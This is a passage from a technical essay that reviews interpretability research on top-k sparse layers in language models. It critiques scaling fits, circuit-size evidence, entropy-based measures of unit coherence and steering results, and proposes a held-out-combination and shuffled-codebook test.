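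The weaker activations of these units vary in how well they fit the labels. A unit labelled as detecting a lesson at the end of a story responds most strongly to "learned a hard lesson", and at a tenth of that strength it still responds to "learned that". Another unit responds most strongly to the colon or dash in phrases like "something they had never seen before: a dead bird", and at about a tenth of that strength to the word "It" in "It was foolish to throw the telephone away". This weaker response might be a loose extension of the same idea or an unrelated use.

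### Width and sparsity

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with seven widths and five levels of sparsity, including no limit at all. For a layer with 256M units, of which K may be active, they fitted the prediction loss as

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015).

The fit explains 94% of the variation between models. Doubling the width lowers the loss by about 2.6%, while cutting K from 64 to 8 raises it by about 3.2%. Making a layer about 2.3 times as wide (8^0.4) can therefore offset that cut in K.

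With 8,192 units, cutting K from 64 to 8 also reduces the number of possible code words from about 2⁵³⁶ to 2⁸⁹. The model performs almost as well with the smaller number, which suggests that it had far more code words than it needed. But the fit does not show which inputs share a unit, so a width test would still have to examine the units at each width. The published AutoInterp scores cover only one of the 28 top-k models. All the models started from the same random seed, so it is also unknown whether a training run with a different seed would produce the same units.

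### Small circuits

Researchers often take a small circuit as a sign of clear units. To find each circuit, Korznikov and colleagues added units until the circuit alone gave the predicted word at least 95% of its original probability. They did this for "Jack was hungry" and 15 other prompts, such as "The pirate looked at the map to find the hidden", which the model continues with "treasure". For 15 of the 16 prompts, the circuit needed at most 50 units, and the median was 12.

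They also tested the reverse, by setting only the circuit's units to zero. For the hungry-Jack prompt, the probability of "eat" fell to a fifth of its original value, while setting eleven random units to zero changed almost nothing. For a prompt that ends in "mirror", three units were enough to produce the word, but it kept 90% of its probability without them, evidently because other units supported the same prediction. So switching off a unit can have little effect even when its label correctly describes what it does.

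Comparing the circuits for different inputs would help distinguish compositional from arbitrary reuse, because it would show whether a unit that appears in several circuits does the same job in each. Circuit size doesn't distinguish them, because it measures only how many units are needed for one input. In the 64-item layer, for example, the circuit for "red car" has two units in both the compositional and the shuffled code.

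*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* comes closer to this because it looks for one circuit that works for many sentences. It studies Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model without a top-k rule. The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find the units that make verbs agree with their subjects, and tested these units on 40 other pairs. About 200 units were enough for nearly perfect results. The model still preferred the right verb form when only these units varied and all others were fixed at their averages. The preference nearly disappeared when only these units were fixed.

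Units found with one group of nouns also helped with another, which is some evidence of compositional reuse. They would not have helped if the model had assigned code words to nouns at random. The evidence is limited because the sentences follow only four templates, and the test is stronger the more nouns in the 40 pairs are new. The choice of units also mattered, since circuits built from the layers' outputs, where no activation function acts on each number separately, needed about 100 times as many elements.

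In the same work, the researchers tracked a single unit across 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" According to an automatically generated description, the unit responds to the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals. By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, the researchers could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. This is the closest experiment described here to a consistency test, since the unit has a similar effect for many different states. But the questions have almost the same wording and all concern capitals, so the unit might still serve unrelated purposes in other text. Another unit in the Dallas circuit promotes the answer "Austin" but is described as "words ending in 'un'", so its role there gives little idea of the other inputs that activate it.

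### Squeezing a sparse layer into a dense one

To see how polysemantic units arise, Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller layer to imitate the middle layer of their top-k model. The smaller layer has 1,024 units instead of 8,192 and no top-k rule. It was fairly accurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

They then measured how the dense units represent each sparse unit. For each sparse unit, they averaged every dense unit's activation over the inputs for which that sparse unit is active, then scaled the averages to sum to one. About 20 dense units account for 80% of this total. In the other direction, each dense unit gets 80% of its total from about 150 sparse units. The second number follows from the first by the sharing count, since 8,192 × 20 / 1,024 = 160. It measures how much sharing there is, but it would be about the same whether the 150 sparse units were closely related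 or had nothing in common.

One example suggests that the sparse units that influence the same dense unit are often unrelated. The four with the most influence on one dense unit respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon". The "own" unit helps predict a part of the body, the "they" unit a verb, the "together" unit words such as "again", and the "upon" unit an expression of time. Korznikov and colleagues describe the four as semantically unrelated, and it is hard to find a short label that covers them all.

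However, they also found that sparse units which are often active together have more similar sets of dense units. They measured this with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The average distance was 0.29 for pairs of sparse units that are active together far more often than chance, and 0.44 for pairs that are active together less often than chance. If dense units were assigned wholly arbitrarily, one might expect no difference.

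Part of the difference is automatic, though. If two sparse units are active for some of the same inputs, their averages include the same dense activations. Suppose both are active equally often and share a fraction q of their inputs. The shared part cancels when one average is subtracted from the other, so the distance is roughly

d = (1 − q) · D,

where D is the distance based on the inputs that activate only one of the two. If D were 0.44 for related pairs as well, a q of 0.34 would be enough to bring d down to 0.29. The threshold for "often active together" was a pointwise mutual information above 5. This is the logarithm of how many times more often than chance two units are active together. If the logarithm is natural, the pairs coincide at least 148 times as often as chance. For units that are active at about 0.1% of positions, as the average unit is, q is then at least 0.14. Shared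 inputs could therefore explain much of the difference, and possibly all of it.

Recomputing the distances without the inputs that activate both units would remove this effect. Comparing the related pairs with random pairs would also help, since the pairs with a distance of 0.44 tend not to occur together. If a difference remained, features that occur together would share units, much as the Wikipedia autoencoder stored "December" near "Christmas". Such sharing is less arbitrary than a shuffle but doesn't require a common component.

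Korznikov and colleagues also compared each dense unit's weights with a weighted average of the weights of the sparse units it draws on. The average cosine similarity was about 0.60, against 0.15 for a shuffled baseline. They conclude that the weights of a polysemantic unit are "not arbitrary", meaning that they are a mixture of the weights of the features the unit represents. This could be equally true of a unit whose features were chosen at random, so the result explains how a unit can respond to 150 features but does not show that those features are related.

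These results all concern the dense imitation. They support the idea that a shortage of units leads to arbitrary sharing, and they do so with features learned from real text, whereas most earlier tests used artificial ones. They do not show whether the 8,192 units of the original layer also share some features arbitrarily, because the analysis treats each unit as a single feature from the start.

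In another experiment on the same layer, a transcoder with the same width and number of active units reproduced the layer's output with an error of about 1%. But the average cosine similarity between each original unit's output vector and its closest match in the transcoder was only 0.71. For a sparse autoencoder, the error was about 4% and the similarity 0.47. Two layers can compute nearly the same function with noticeably different units, so a substitute with readable units is weak evidence about the units of the layer it replaces.

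### Measuring how widely a unit responds

Takahashi and colleagues applied the top-k rule to larger models trained on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Their rule acts on the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It keeps 64 of the 1,024 or 2,048 values in every layer except the last two. They started with an ordinary dense model and introduced the rule gradually over the first fifth of training.

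Their first measure, token entropy, describes how widely a unit's activity spreads over the vocabulary. If h(i) is the unit's activation at position i and N is the total number of positions, then for each token d

μ_d = (1/N) Σ h(i), summed over the positions where token d occurs,

p_d = μ_d / Σ μ, and H_token = −Σ p_d log p_d.

Units in the top-k layers respond to tokens far more narrowly than units in the ordinary model. Token entropy measures this spread and is zero for a unit that responds to a single token. In 24-layer models, it was between 6 and 7 in all the top-k layers. In the ordinary model, it was about 9.4 in the first layers, dropped in the next few and rose again to between 8 and 9. If the logarithm is natural, an entropy of 6 to 7 corresponds to an even spread over roughly 400 to 1,100 of the 32,000 tokens, and 9.4 corresponds to about 12,000.

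Units with lower token entropy do not necessarily respond more coherently. In both the compositional and the shuffled code, each unit responds equally to eight items, so its entropy over items is ln 8, or about 2.1, whether the items are all red or unrelated. A top-k rule also tends to lower token entropy by making each unit active less often. As printed, the formula for token entropy divides by the number of all positions instead of the number of times token d occurs. Common words therefore count for more, and a unit that responded equally at every position would not reach the maximum.

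Semantic entropy, the second measure, is meant to capture whether the tokens are related. It starts with the tokens whose average activation for the unit exceeds a threshold. For every pair of these tokens, it takes the cosine similarity of their embeddings, weights the pair by the two tokens' frequencies, and sorts it into one of 1,000 bins according to its similarity. If pᵢ is the share of the total weight in bin i, then

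H_sem = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Average entropy was 4.3 to 4.4 in the ordinary model and 3.0 to 3.7 in the top-k models. Takahashi and colleagues interpret low values as a sign that a unit responds to a coherent set of tokens. But entropy measures how much the similarities differ, not how high they are. If every pair of tokens is equally unrelated, all the pairs fall into one bin and the entropy is also low.

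In the coloured-objects example, suppose each item is one token, all items are equally common, and an item's embedding is the sum of a colour vector and an object vector. If these vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to one another, two different items have a similarity of ½ when they share a colour or an object and 0 when they don't. The formula as printed also pairs each token with itself, which gives a similarity of 1.

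| The eight items that activate a unit | Similarity between different items | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight red things | always ½ | 0.54 bits |
| Eight things with no colour or object in common | always 0 | 0.54 bits |
| Four red things and four blue things of other kinds | ½ or 0 | 1.41 bits |

The unit for red things gets the same score as a unit whose items have nothing in common. The unit with two clear meanings gets a worse score than either. Real embeddings are less regular, so the similarities of both unrelated and related words would spread over several bins.

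The measure also depends on how many tokens pass the threshold. Four equally common tokens have only six different pairs, so their semantic entropy can't exceed 2.75 bits, whatever they mean. With eight tokens, the limit is 4.75 bits. If fewer tokens pass the threshold in a top-k model, its average entropy can fall even if the tokens are no more closely related. Reporting the average similarity next to the entropy, and comparing both with the values for random sets of the same number of tokens, would solve most of these problems.

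### Steering and its price

Takahashi and colleagues chose units with low semantic entropy for their steering experiments and labelled them by hand. Besides the units for "work" and "number", they raised one labelled "history", and the model continued "Once upon a time" with a passage about the Romans and the Greeks. Raising one labelled "science" produced a story about scientists and a young man from Kiev. These results show that single units can push a text towards a topic. But Takahashi and colleagues published only one continuation per unit, always from the same opening, so the results do not show that a unit has the same effect in different contexts. They also added the offset before the top-k rule and at every position, so the raised unit probably displaced others.

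They also followed the "work" unit, entry 894 of the hidden state, through training. Each layer adds to the same hidden state, so the unit can be compared across layers. Early in training it responded selectively to the token "work" only in the lower layers, and later in nearly all layers. This is good evidence of a lasting response to one word, but it doesn't show whether the unit distinguishes paid work from a work of art. According to Ait Hou and Hwa, many units in other models don't make this distinction.

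The top-k rule made the models worse at prediction, and much worse on some tasks. The table compares the largest models, which have 24 layers and 2,048 entries in the hidden state. Lower perplexity is better.

| Test | Ordinary model | Top-k model |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| Accuracy on ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.06% | 32.62% |
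| Accuracy on HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 37.49% | 27.90% |
| Accuracy on LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.81% | 35.11% |

The top-k model's accuracy fell by a few points on LAMBADA and by more than 31 points on ARC-Easy, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences as "just a few points". Most ARC-Easy questions have four possible answers, so the model did only a little better than guessing.

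A smaller experiment suggests that the limit on active units is not the only cause. In an eight-layer model with 1,024 entries, perplexity was 14.67 without the rule, 15.81 when half of the entries could be active, and 16.13 with k = 64. Most of the increase occurred even with the loosest limit.

The reduced ability makes it unclear why a top-k model's units might be simpler. The model might represent the same information more cleanly, or it might leave information out. Korznikov and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including a dense model with the same loss in their comparison. But children's stories require little knowledge, and the researchers note that features for abstract reasoning or facts about the world are beyond a model of this size.

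### Testing units on new prompts and by their inputs

Two methods from 2026 examine units more closely, but neither has been used to study top-k layers. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) applies one to a transformer trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. The method searches a layer's 4,096 units for ones that respond significantly more to one of 16 categories, and finds such units for every category. A language model then guesses what each unit detects and writes new prompts that should or should not activate it. The guesses were right for 75% of the prompts.

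Newly written prompts test recombination better than more passages from the same collection, but only if the negative prompts are close to the concept. Choosing the best of 4,096 units for each category also gives little evidence about the others, which may be much harder to describe.

The other method looks at what drives a unit. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, start from the idea that if a unit responds to unrelated things, different units in the previous layer should be responsible each time. They take the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and calculate, for each region, how much each earlier unit contributes. If earlier unit j has activation qⱼ and a weight wⱼ to the unit, its contribution is

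cⱼ = wⱼ qⱼ.

A clustering algorithm then groups regions with similar patterns of contributions. In their illustration, a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and each of the three has its own group of contributing units. Bağcı and colleagues replace such a unit with several subunits that divide its incoming weights among them. The subunits' sums add up exactly to the original sum, so the network's behaviour doesn't change.

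If a unit stands for one component, the contributions should be similar whatever the component occurs with, so contributions that fall into several separate groups would suggest arbitrary reuse. This inference can fail if a component has more than one route into the unit. A unit for "animal", for instance, might get its input from one earlier unit for fur and another for feathers. The method may also miss a unit's weaker uses, because it starts from the strongest activations. It would be fairly easy to apply to a top-k layer, where each sum is also a weighted combination of earlier values.

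### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that tests held-out combinations or compares the codebook with a shuffled one in a top-k hidden layer, though one may exist. The nearest match, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), tests image models on combinations of properties absent from training. Some pairs of properties were much harder than others. For example, the size and height of an object in one data set were much harder than the scale of an object and of a wall in another. A model with an explicitly disentangled design did best on almost every pair. These results don't show whether single hidden units stand for the properties.

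Without such a test, the published scores for top-k layers are consistent with at least two kinds of layer. In the first, units stand for components such as "tired" and "playing" that recombine freely. In the second, each unit stands for a common combination such as "tired from playing", and a new combination activates whichever units happen to have the highest sums. Both could have an AutoInterp score of 0.87, small circuits and low token entropy. They would differ in how well a readout trained on some combinations worked on others.

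A shuffled baseline would also show how much of the AutoInterp score a plain list of words can achieve. One could consistently give each word the activations of another, unrelated word, so that every unit responds to an arbitrary set of words. If the set is small, a language model could still list its members and sort new passages correctly. Only the part of the score above this baseline would be evidence that the inputs sharing a unit have something in common. Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 models, with copies saved at every tenth of training, so other researchers could run both tests without training a new model.
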